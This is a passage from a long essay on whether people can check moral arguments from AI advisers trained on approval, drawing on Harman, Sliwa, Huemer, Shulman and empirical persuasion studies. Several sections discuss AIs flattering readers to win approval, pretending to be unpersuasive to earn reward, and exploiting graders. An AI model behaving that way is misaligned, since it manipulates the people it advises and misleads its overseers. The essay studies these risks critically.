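The good adviser and the mediocre one now look almost the same. Agreeing with the reader on 12 of 20 questions is only about 1.3 times as likely for the good adviser as for the mediocre one. The adviser that has learned what the reader likes to hear gets the best score, and training on approval encourages advisers to learn this.

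Easy questions help a little. Cholbi notes that nearly everyone knows straightforward moral truths, such as that there is something to be said against lying and for keeping promises. An adviser that got these wrong would show that it was unreliable. But an adviser could get them right with only ordinary decency and still have no real insight into a harder question, such as the ethics of keeping pets.

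### Do moral facts explain anything we observe?

In 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a deeper reason for doubting that observation could check a moral claim. He compared two observations:

- A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton."
- Someone turns a corner, sees a group of young people setting fire to a cat, and thinks that this is wrong.

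The best explanation of the physicist's observation includes a proton, because without one there would probably have been no trail to see. Harman argued that to explain the second observation, we need to assume only that the cat is burning and that the observer has certain moral attitudes. Whether the act is wrong seems to make no difference to what the observer thinks.

Perrin's thirteen methods could agree about the number of molecules because molecules affect how grains settle and how much helium collects. If Harman is right, moral facts affect nothing that anyone can observe, so no set of instruments or witnesses could agree *because of* them.

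The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon disagrees. He thinks moral facts do explain things, according to *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a page for a philosophy course. In his best-known example, Hitler's moral depravity helps explain Hitler's actions. Sturgeon would also say that the observer thinks burning the cat is wrong because it *is* wrong. If the act were not wrong, it would have to be different in some way, perhaps painless or necessary, and then the observer might not have condemned it.

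Sturgeon may be right, but his reply works only for people who already accept that pointless cruelty is wrong. Harman's physicist also needs a theory to interpret a vapor trail, but physicists can usually test such a theory further by making predictions that could fail. Two people who disagree about whether keeping pets is wrong can make all the same predictions about dogs, owners and veterinary bills, so observing these things won't settle their disagreement.

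Harman's challenge also complicates the likelihood ratio. Many philosophers think basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false. If so, it is unclear what it means to ask what the adviser would have argued if keeping pets had been wrong, or if it hadn't been. The reader can avoid this problem by considering many moral conclusions at once, as in the earlier calculations. The ratio between the adviser's success rates with true and false conclusions still makes sense, although nobody can measure it.

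### Judging advice by its results

One way to challenge the third step is to look at what happens to people who take moral advice. Suppose a woman in a close-knit village advises her neighbors on quarrels, debts and the care of elderly parents. The neighbors can see whose lives went better after following her advice, and whose went worse, when nothing else important had changed. If things go well in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation may be that she knows what people ought to do. Judging whether things went well takes only elementary moral reasoning, so it doesn't make her advice redundant.

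This kind of feedback could expose a bad adviser. If families keep breaking up after following someone's advice, their neighbors have good reason to stop listening to that person, whatever moral theory the neighbors hold. But people tend to seek advice, like migraine treatment, when things are at their worst, and many of their troubles would have eased anyway.

A more serious problem is that feedback depends on a view of what counts as better. Doing the right thing can make a person's own life worse, as when an employee reports a fraud and loses their job. The advice to report it was bad if we judge it only by its effect on the employee. We could include everyone the fraud would have hurt, but then we need to decide whose interests count and how much, which is often what the moral question was about. If people who follow the adviser's argument give up their dogs, they may be lonelier, and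 fewer dogs will be born. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether keeping dogs was wrong.

Feedback is also a less independent check on an AI adviser than on the woman in the village. People who report that their lives have improved are expressing a kind of approval, which the adviser's training rewarded. An adviser that makes people feel better about what they already wanted to do could get excellent feedback.

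### Does the demand for a check prove too much?

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, accepts that people have no independent access to moral facts but denies that this makes it wrong to rely on others' moral judgments. Her main reply is that this lack of access would also make it wrong for people to rely on their own judgments, since they can't check those against the facts either. It therefore can't explain why they should prefer their own judgment to someone else's.

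She adds that the demand would rule out many other beliefs that people rightly hold. Nobody can assess another person's eyesight without relying on their own senses at some point, or another person's mathematics without relying on somebody's mathematical reasoning. She also objects to identifying experts by asking them controversial questions. A patient deciding whether to trust a doctor about headache pills, for example, doesn't first ask for the cure for cancer.

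On Sliwa's view, people only need a reason to think that someone is reliable on the question at hand, and they often have one. In one of her examples, a couple wonders whether it would be fair to ask the groom's wealthier parents to pay more toward the wedding. A friend has no stake in the answer, so is less likely to be biased. Other people have had more practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, much as an experienced doctor sees things in an X-ray that a student misses.

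Sliwa's argument defends ordinary trust well, such as Tom and Sara's trust in a friend they have no particular reason to doubt. But the adviser's reader knows that training selected the adviser's arguments for winning approval. By Sliwa's standard, the reader needs a reason to think the adviser is reliable on this question, and the debunking argument has removed the obvious one.

What Sliwa says about controversy supports the same conclusion. In one of her cases, Eleanor comes to believe, on the word of a normally reliable friend, that eating meat is wrong. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake, because thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about the question, and another friend might have told Eleanor the opposite. She compares it to asking one expert whether a painting is a Monet when experts are divided. Most moral conclusions that surprise people are controversial, or would be if more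 people had heard of them.

A check doesn't have to involve observation. Mathematicians can't observe numbers, but they can rely on shared axioms and definitions. Moral reasoning lacks such a shared basis, and moral philosophers who have much the same information still disagree widely, including about the premises of formal proofs.

Sliwa's main point also applies to the reader's original 10%, which came from moral judgment that nobody has checked against the facts. Undercutting the adviser's argument returns the reader to that 10%, but doesn't show that it was a good starting point.

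### Have moral traditions converged on the truth?

If societies with different histories reached the same moral conclusions, their agreement might serve as a check, as the agreement of Perrin's methods did. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the world is converging on liberalism in a broad sense, which means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

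His evidence covers many subjects. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Over two centuries, slavery went from widely accepted to illegal in every country. No country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the time he wrote. Attitudes to torture, conquest, racial segregation and votes for women moved in the same direction.

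Huemer rejects other explanations. He argues that genes change too slowly to explain the end of racial segregation laws in the United States in the 1960s, and that cultural drift wouldn't move so many countries in the same direction on so many issues for centuries. He finds the same pattern in science. Early societies had very different accounts of how the continents formed, including an Iroquois account in which a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back, but scientists everywhere now accept plate tectonics. He concludes that people are gradually overcoming their biases and recognizing moral truths.

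Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that these trends are not independent. He traces them to several connected causes:

- **Movements influenced one another.** Campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality appealed to rights in similar ways.
- **Countries influenced one another.** Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations, and India's independence movement inspired others.
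- **They had common experiences.** Many countries grew richer, industrialized and lived through the world wars.
- **They faced similar problems.** Moral rules often help people cooperate, so societies with similar problems tend to adopt similar rules.

Hopster also questions whether moral insight came at the right time to explain the changes. People had questioned slavery long before abolitionists had much success. According to historical research he cites, abolitionists eventually succeeded because wage labor had by then provided a workable alternative.

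In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) argues that the pressure toward liberalism comes from inside each society, which allows societies more independence from one another. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or killed, so when they gain some power, they demand better treatment. He thinks hunter-gatherers did this long ago, when they overthrew dominant males and enforced equality among adult men. As societies become safer, people also find it easier to empathize with others. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so societies would have converged on liberalism whether or not it was objectively correct.

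Even if Cofnas is right that each society moved toward liberalism separately, their agreement is evidence of moral truth only if moral truth influenced them. The two clinics could likewise have agreed without contact even if the drug did nothing. If realism and Cofnas's account predict the convergence about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the convergence doesn't favor either. Cofnas accepts that the convergence doesn't refute realism.

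Convergence is an even less useful check on *surprising* moral conclusions, because people have seldom converged on them yet. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves. Someone who met a good argument against slavery in his time and looked for agreement among moral traditions would have found that most of them accepted slavery. Such agreement may come only centuries after someone needs it to check an argument. An AI adviser's agreement with many moral traditions doesn't count as a separate source, because the adviser has learned from their writings.

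### How the answer depends on what moral truth is

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and whether they can be true. So far the argument has mostly assumed that moral facts are independent of people's attitudes. On other views, some checks become possible in principle:

| What makes a moral claim true | What could check it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
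| A fact that is independent of everyone's attitudes and affects nothing observable | Only more moral reasoning | No test that doesn't rely on moral judgment |
| What serves everyone's interests | Evidence about how rules affect people's lives | Many people deny that this is what morality is |
| What people would endorse after full reflection | Reflection by people the persuader hasn't influenced | Nobody has ever reflected fully |
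| Each person's own deepest commitments | That person's own reflection | The persuader may change the commitments |

Cofnas's explanation would be encouraging if the second view is right and moral rules are correct when they serve everyone's interests. People who push for their own interests would then be responding to something morally relevant, and the results would be some evidence about which rules are correct.

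The third view is a form of constructivism. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) describes a simple version, in which the moral facts are whatever a certain process of fully informed reflection would lead to if it started from people's actual moral views. If this is right, we could test the conclusion about pets by asking people who have never heard the adviser's argument to study the facts, discuss the question and think about it for a month. If most of them came to think that keeping pets is wrong, that would be evidence that full reflection would lead to the same conclusion.

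Suppose such a test would pass 80% of true moral conclusions and 20% of false ones if constructivism is correct, and half of each if it isn't. A reader who was sure of constructivism could go from 10% confidence in a conclusion to 31% after it passed. A reader who thought constructivism had a 30% chance of being correct could go from 10% to only about 14%. Being unsure what morality is therefore weakens a check, even when people carry it out perfectly.

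The test must also distinguish reflection from persuasion. If people read the adviser's argument while they reflect, their endorsement might show only that the argument is convincing. This problem is especially serious for the fourth view, which holds that a moral claim is true for a person whenever it fits their deepest commitments. An adviser that permanently changed those commitments could make its conclusion true for that person. To rule this out, the view would have to count only commitments that the person had before the adviser's influence or would have had without it.

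Rejecting realism doesn't always remove the original difficulty. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that some constructivists think the same moral truths hold for everyone. For example, Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to certain principles. On her view, a reader can be wrong about keeping pets, just as on a realist view, and may find the mistake no easier to detect.

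### Intuitions as the last check

When moral philosophers can't settle an argument any other way, they often compare its conclusion with their intuitions, meaning how a case strikes them before they reason about it. A reader may feel that a woman who rescues a stray dog and gives it a good home has done nothing wrong. This intuition seems to count against the adviser's conclusion, and it came from the reader rather than the adviser.

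But intuitions are also open to debunking. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has strongly influenced people's values. For instance, ancestors who felt bound to care for their own children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not any such duty existed. According to Street, there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths independent of people's attitudes would have helped anyone reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that evolution favored matched those truths. Street concludes that moral truth is better understood as depending on people's attitudes.

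Dale and Saad doubt that this move always avoids the problem. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if they reflected with full information, including how it evolved. Then even on a constructivist view, information about the belief's evolution is evidence against it. Constructivism is also a claim about what morality is, and evolution might have distorted people's judgments about that too.

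If Street's argument undermined every moral judgment, it would undermine the adviser's premises, the reader's objections and the original 10%. Dale and Saad note that when an argument threatens so much of what people believe, rejecting it may be more reasonable than accepting it. Narrower versions are easier to accept. Dale and Saad mention philosophers who argue that evolution discredits selfish values but not universal benevolence, or that it discredits favoring humans over other animals.

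Narrow debunking arguments are useful to a persuader because it can choose where to apply them. The adviser might argue that the reader's fondness for pets comes from an instinct to look after human infants and should therefore be ignored. But the adviser's own argument relies on pity for a dog shut in an apartment, and that pity may come from the same instinct. A persuader that debunks only the fondness is like the hired arguer who lists only the signs that favor box B. The reader should ask what explains the intuitions on both sides.

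A second problem, unrelated to evolution, is that the adviser may have learned which examples produce the intuitions it needs and in what order to present them, just as it can search for premises that seem obvious. By the end, the reader's intuition about the rescued dog may have changed, and they may not be able to tell whether they have learned something or merely given in.

Readers can partly guard against this by writing down their intuitions about several cases before they read the argument. The adviser can't have shaped those intuitions, although evolution and upbringing may have. If an intuition changes during reading, the change is an effect of the argument, so the reader can't also count it as independent support for the argument.

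### How people respond to moral advice from AI

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies in Britain on how carefully people assess moral advice about everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one. The language model GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each side.

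In the first study, 189 people read advice that favored either the selfish or the unselfish options. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Answers from those who got selfish advice were about 13 points more selfish. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced them.

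The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record matters. Participants answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw normal advice about the original dilemma and answered it again. Participants who had seen the useless advice thought much less of the chatbot, but its record had no detectable effect on how much they changed their answers. The average change across all groups was 18.5 points.

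In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with one of three kinds of support:

- **Good reasons:** the original advice, which argued for example that the extra $100 could be useful.
- **No reasons:** a recommendation followed by a neutral description of the dilemma.
- **Absurd reasons:** for example, that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, or that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price.

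Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted the effect of the absurd reasons and treat it with caution. They interpret the results to mean that people defer to moral advice as long as it seems good enough, and withdraw their trust if they notice something plainly wrong.

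If so, people do check moral advice, but only for obvious faults, and an argument produced by training on approval would almost never contain those. But the reader of a long argument may well pay more attention to the reasons than someone who reads four sentences about a laptop, and the studies used an older model. The second and third studies used only dilemmas on which the advice had worked in the first study.

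These dilemmas have no answer key, so the studies can't show how often the advice led people to the truth. But advice moved people in both directions. In the second study, answers changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 points after unselfish advice. When an adviser can move people about equally well toward either of two opposite answers, the fact that they moved is almost no evidence of which answer is right.

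### What a missing certificate means for a moral claim

Nobody knows how to certify most true moral conclusions, so the adviser's lack of a proof, trial or successful prediction is almost no evidence against its moral conclusion.

The opposite conclusion, that keeping pets is permissible, has no certificate either. A reader who rejected every moral claim that lacks a certificate would have to reject their own moral views as well as the adviser's.

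The factual parts of a moral argument can be checked more easily. If the adviser says that most dogs suffer when their owners go to work, and gives no source even when the reader asks for one, the missing source should count against the claim as much as it would in an argument about medicine. The reader should also check how much the moral conclusion depends on the claim.

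## What can stand in for the missing checks?

Most moral arguments mix claims that people can check with claims that they can't. Suppose the adviser argues that it is wrong to farm crickets for food. The reader starts at 10% and knows of no other reason to object to cricket farming. They divide the argument into five premises, give each the credence they would have given it before reading, and then have other people check what they can:

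| Premise | Credence at first | What could check it | Credence after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms kill crickets in ways that would be very painful to any animal that feels pain | 80% | Farm inspections | 98% |
| Crickets feel pain | 40% | Experiments, in part | 60% |
| People could easily do without farmed crickets | 80% | Prices and nutritional data | 95% |
| A cricket's pain matters morally | 50% | Nothing independent | 50% |
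| It is wrong to cause pain that matters for something people could easily do without | 80% | Nothing independent | 80% |

If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true rises from 10% to 22%. Even if the checks had made the three factual premises certain, it would have risen only to 40%, the reader's credence that both moral premises are true. But if experiments had lowered the chance that crickets feel pain to 5%, the reader's credence in the conclusion would have fallen to about 2%. Factual checks can therefore greatly weaken a moral argument, but they can't raise a reader's credence in its conclusion above their credence that its moral premises are all true.

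The reader can also have someone check the logic. Suppose the adviser uses "pain" to mean any reaction to injury when it discusses experiments, but an experience that feels bad when it discusses morality. A formal version of the argument has to use one meaning throughout. Only the second meaning makes the fourth premise plausible. Experiments on how crickets behave are weaker evidence that anything feels bad to them, so the second premise rises only to 60%.

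The reader has to use the credences they had in the moral premises before reading the argument. If the adviser has made both premises seem 95% likely, the same calculation gives 50% instead of 22%, and the whole difference comes from persuasion.

Partial checks would have been useful in many past moral disputes. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Carl Shulman points out that people often bundle false factual claims with claims about values. Opponents of letting women into a profession sometimes argued that women didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. The divine right of kings likewise depended on there having been a divine mandate. These false claims defended the existing order, so the reader should check the factual case for farming crickets as carefully as the case against it.

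### Trusting AIs that do well on other questions

The two moral premises still need something to support them. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an August 2026 guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought, considers several ways in which AI might supply it. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%. The plan that the post treats as arguably the most promising comes from Shulman:

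1. Developers build several extremely capable AIs that follow different rules of reasoning. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another to simple general principles.
2. They test the AIs on questions whose answers people can verify, in fields such as math, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the AIs with the best records about morality, and trust the answers.

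Shulman adds in the interview that the rules should be few and simple, because a huge set could hide a ready-made answer to every question. Shulman also proposes that developers train an AI to deceive people while following the rules, and keep improving the rules until deception fails. They could then test the system on hard questions from history, such as whether an AI with only the knowledge of 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. Shulman admits that there are few independent tests of this kind, since an AI that has learned the answer about quantum mechanics also has a clue about nuclear weapons.

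Simple rules have made a large difference in science. Shulman says that when researchers repeat studies from prestigious journals, they may get the same result for only about half of them. The share is much higher when a journal commits to publishing a study before anyone has seen the results, because the researchers then gain little by choosing whichever analysis looks best.

Shulman's plan would appeal to the adviser's reader mainly because developers would choose the AI for being right on questions where anyone can check the answer, rather than for winning approval. The reader could ask it for only a verdict on cricket farming, without an argument that might sway them. Developers could also set the rules before anyone knew what they implied about crickets, so nobody could pick rules to get a particular answer.

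The plan assumes that the best rules for checkable questions are also the best for moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this may be false, because getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. A test can't rank AIs on a difference that never affects their answers. Suppose that one AI treats the common intuition that insects hardly matter as evidence, and another treats it as a bias. Forecasts of the weather or an election don't depend on this, so the two could get the same score and still disagree about how much insects matter.

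Some habits from science could do harm when AIs apply them to morality. Scientists favor simple theories partly because these have often made good predictions. An AI that applies this preference to ethics may favor a single principle, such as maximizing welfare, over common-sense morality, which has many separate duties, though nobody has been able to test whether simpler moral theories are more often true.

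Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks several abilities are relevant to philosophy, including logic and the well-calibrated confidence of good forecasters. But he also explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* why ethics is harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick feedback. People can't yet grade a forecast about 2050, but they can grade the same forecaster's predictions about next month, whereas ethics never provides this kind of feedback.

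The little evidence available suggests that skill carries over only partly from mathematics to philosophy. AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, yet Bentham's Bulldog judges current models to be worse at philosophy than doctoral students, though better than most undergraduates. The commenter who criticized Claude's impossibility proofs had found language models surprisingly bad even at the mathematical parts of philosophy, and suggested this may be because they learn from text that contains little bad mathematics but an enormous amount of bad philosophy. These are two people's impressions of the quality of the models' reasoning, which is easier to judge than whether the conclusions are true.

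Suppose an AI chosen by Shulman's method would be right about 90% of yes-or-no moral questions if its skill carried over to them, and 50% if it didn't. A reader who thought the two cases equally likely could go from 10% confidence in a conclusion to about 21% after the AI endorsed it. A reader who gave carryover only a 20% chance could go from 10% to about 13%.

### A ladder of AI philosophers

In another of the post's proposals, human philosophers grade AIs on how well the AIs reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. Developers train the AIs until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

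This works only if judges at every level can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. People often can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of recent decades, did excellent work than to match it. Bentham's Bulldog admits that judges at some level might lack this ability. Equally skilled philosophers might also reach different conclusions, so that the ideal Kantian is no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian.

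The post says less about what the grades reward. Training on grades favors whatever the graders find convincing, as in the earlier example of philosophers grading arguments, and a ladder could repeat the problem at each level. Suppose the philosophers tend to miss the shift in the meaning of "pain". The first generation of AIs could learn to make that shift and see nothing wrong with it, and would then give the next generation high marks for doing the same. A later AI might be clever enough to notice the mistake but get a lower mark for objecting. If each of ten generations has a 5% chance of adding a lasting flaw of this kind, the last generation has about a 40% chance of having at least one such flaw.

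Experiments on a single level of such a ladder show that it matters whether the AI faces an opponent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained models to win debates against an opponent, and the judges became more accurate even though the training didn't use the correct answers. When the researchers trained a model to convince a judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy didn't improve with more training. The math-trained model described earlier even became less accurate. A ladder should therefore be safer if every AI has to face a critic, although critics can learn to persuade too.

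Developers could test a ladder in mathematics by hiding the correct answers from every grader and comparing the grades with the answers afterward. If grades kept rising after accuracy stopped improving, the graders would have begun to reward persuasiveness. A ladder that passed this test might still fail in ethics, for the same reasons that a good forecaster might. Carlsmith also suggests using tools that reveal how an AI reasons, so that people can judge the process as well as the answer. Such a tool might show that an AI chose an example because graders tend to like it.

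### Agreement among differently built AIs

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several different AIs and trusting them where they agree. If they were all finding the truth, they should converge. Trusting their agreement means assuming that the truth would be the best explanation for it.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The problem may be worse in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs will probably pick up many human intuitions from the human writing they learn from, and considers this an advantage because it answers the worry that a system with no feelings might not be able to see why pain is bad. If so, different AIs will also pick up the same moral intuitions, including any that are wrong. If five AIs agree that crickets hardly matter, they may only be repeating what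 most people have written about insects.

Moral theories raise a similar question. Major theories, including consequentialism, Kantianism and virtue ethics, seem to give the same practical advice in many situations. *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory* (Kappel, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is harder than most people would think to explain why this agreement should be reassuring, even for someone who isn't a skeptic about moral knowledge.

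According to *Looking Back and Ahead*, the agreement may have come about because rival schools spent decades adjusting their theories in response to one another's objections. Consequentialists, for example, changed their account of what is valuable several times. If the objections were good, the changes may have brought every theory closer to the truth. But if philosophers objected mainly to conclusions that most of them disliked, the theories would have converged on what most philosophers already believed, whether or not it was true. AIs could converge in the same way if the same philosophers graded them all.

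Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If AIs built in different ways give opposite answers about crickets, and the question has a single right answer, at least some of them are wrong. Carlsmith doubts that every moral question has one. He thinks different alien species might well converge on how to assess the safety of a new technology, but not on ethics. If the question about crickets has no single right answer, the AIs could all be reasoning well from different starting points.

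Agreement between AIs can be more informative when their builders want different answers. Shulman hopes that rival political groups will help create and audit AI models, so that each group has one it can trust. If a model built by the cricket industry and another built by animal advocates both concluded that cricket farming was wrong, the industry model's conclusion would be stronger evidence.

### Training an AI to persuade less well

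The blogger who asked Claude for impossibility proofs has proposed changing the persuader instead, to get an AI that is unusually good at being correct and unusually bad at convincing people of falsehoods. Roughly, developers would train the AI on human feedback but penalize it for winning approval whenever they could prove its answer was wrong.

If training made a skilled persuader much less successful with false conclusions, a convincing argument would again be good evidence. If it cut that success from 90% to 10% and changed nothing else, a convincing argument would raise the reader's credence from 10% to 51%. A similar approach has worked on factual questions, where telling a model to use only accurate arguments greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

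The blogger worries that the idea might increase risk overall and probably wouldn't work, since this kind of training probably isn't enough to prevent misaligned goals in general. The AI might also only pretend to be bad at persuasion to earn the reward, the blogger adds. Another problem, which Shulman's plan shares, is that developers could penalize wrong answers only where they can prove them wrong. The AI might therefore learn to be unpersuasive about arithmetic but remain just as persuasive about moral questions, such as those about crickets.

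### The case for ignoring arguments that nobody can check

None of these proposals can help a reader who has to decide now. Such a reader could carry on as if they had never read the argument.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a policy like this, which he called "epistemic learned helplessness", in a 2013 essay. He had read books that rewrote ancient history, and they convinced him. The rebuttals then convinced him too, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that feeling convinced was no guide to the truth in this field, and that he would do better to ignore the arguments and accept what most experts believed. By the same reasoning, when a skilled persuader's argument convinces us, that is almost no evidence that its conclusion is true.

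Other writers describe arguments as a security risk. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, who imagines a system that produces the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. Dai fears that people could then no longer join a discussion without risking their values being "hijacked". Another writer, Benquo, wonders whether most people already live in such a world. If so, taking arguments at face value would be a "security vulnerability" for them, and it would make sense to ask instead whether the speaker seems friendly.

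Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools and defenses against them to improve gradually, so that public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, has since reported on a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans. That result doesn't show how far defenses have improved, so Kokotajlo could still be right about the balance between tools and defenses.

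Judging speakers by their friendliness would be a poor defense against the adviser, because training on approval makes an AI good at seeming friendly. Using another AI to filter out manipulation wouldn't be simple either, because the filter would need to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and Carlsmith thinks philosophers' understanding of that difference is underdeveloped. He notes that direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify.

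### The case against ignoring them

A person who ignores every moral argument they can't check will keep their current moral views, however bad those are. In Aristotle's time, such a person would have kept accepting slavery.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, thinks people today are probably making mistakes of similar size. The essay quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that many past societies, or even one, avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. The essay's main example is the suffering of wild animals. Nearly all sentient beings are wild animals, yet most decisions give their interests no weight, and most people have never thought about whether these animals matter.

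Ignoring arguments also has drawbacks outside ethics. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, earlier studies found that conversations with AI could reduce skepticism about vaccines and climate change. Clark quotes the view that cheap persuasion could help public defenders, small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. But people can check many claims about vaccines, so a reader can accept those arguments and still be wary of arguments that nobody can check. Alexander's example was similarly limited to one field.

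The history of moral error is a good reason to think that some surprising moral conclusions are true, but it doesn't show which ones. Suppose a reader therefore believes that 20% of conclusions like the adviser's are true, instead of 10%. The skilled persuader's argument still raises their credence only from 20% to 21%. A reader who worries about being like Aristotle has a reason to look for better arguments and better checks, but not to accept whichever argument a persuader gives them.

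The essay's answer is to hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values as they learn. It would first require the AIs to show that they have no hidden aims and to do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. It also calls for a period in which people still make the major decisions, mostly in consultation with AI. One version would hand over decisions to a group of different AIs only if they reached a consensus.

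The essay argues that values will change greatly over long periods unless someone locks in today's, which would be as frightening as letting the ancient Egyptians fix everyone's values forever. It is therefore better, on this view, for values to change through careful reflection than through whatever happens to spread. This is a strong argument against locking in current values but a weaker one for handing decisions to AIs, because people would first have to establish that the AIs were good at moral philosophy. To test this, the essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing philosophy benchmarks. The survey would measure philosophers' approval, and a benchmark would need an answer key that nobody has for the hard questions. An AI's success at running a company would show good judgment about business, but not about moral questions such as whether a cricket's pain matters.

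### Acting while the question is open

People don't have to believe a conclusion to act on it. Suppose that continuing to eat crickets if farming them is wrong would be ten times as bad as giving them up if it isn't. Giving them up is then the better choice for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that farming them is wrong.

This reasoning supports caution, but little of that support comes from the adviser's argument. The reader was at 10% before reading it, so if the figure of ten is right, they already had a reason to give up crickets. The argument may still have helped by drawing their attention to a choice they had never considered.

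The figure of ten needs as much scrutiny as the conclusion. If the adviser persuades the reader that the harm would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and almost any argument would justify acting. A persuader that can't make its conclusion believable could try to make the stakes seem enormous instead. The reader should estimate the stakes from facts that other people have checked, and from moral views they held before reading.

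They can also prefer actions that are easy to undo. Someone at 22% might stop buying cricket flour, or give money to research on whether insects feel pain. A government might pause permits for new cricket farms for five years, which is much easier to reverse than a permanent ban. But people may never undo an action even when they could, because they often come to believe in what they have been doing. The reader could guard against this by writing down at the start what evidence would make them change course.

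Waiting is another option. Carlsmith points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life usually goes on. Mistakes are most serious when they lead people permanently down the wrong path. He suggests people might leave some sensitive questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until they have AIs that can help much more. He is more worried about manipulation, a problem that can't wait because the advanced AIs people use in the meantime will already be able to manipulate them. An AI trying not to manipulate people might not be able to just ask them what they consider manipulative, since the way it framed the question could determine the answer.

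How long to wait depends on what could change in the meantime. Better experiments might reveal a lot about cricket pain within five years, but moral views may take much longer to change. In a November 2026 Forethought article on how long humanity might need to reflect, Stefan Torges holds that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". If farming crickets is wrong, every year of waiting adds to the harm. A reader waiting for someone to settle whether a cricket's pain matters could wait forever, so they should set a deadline for deciding anyway.
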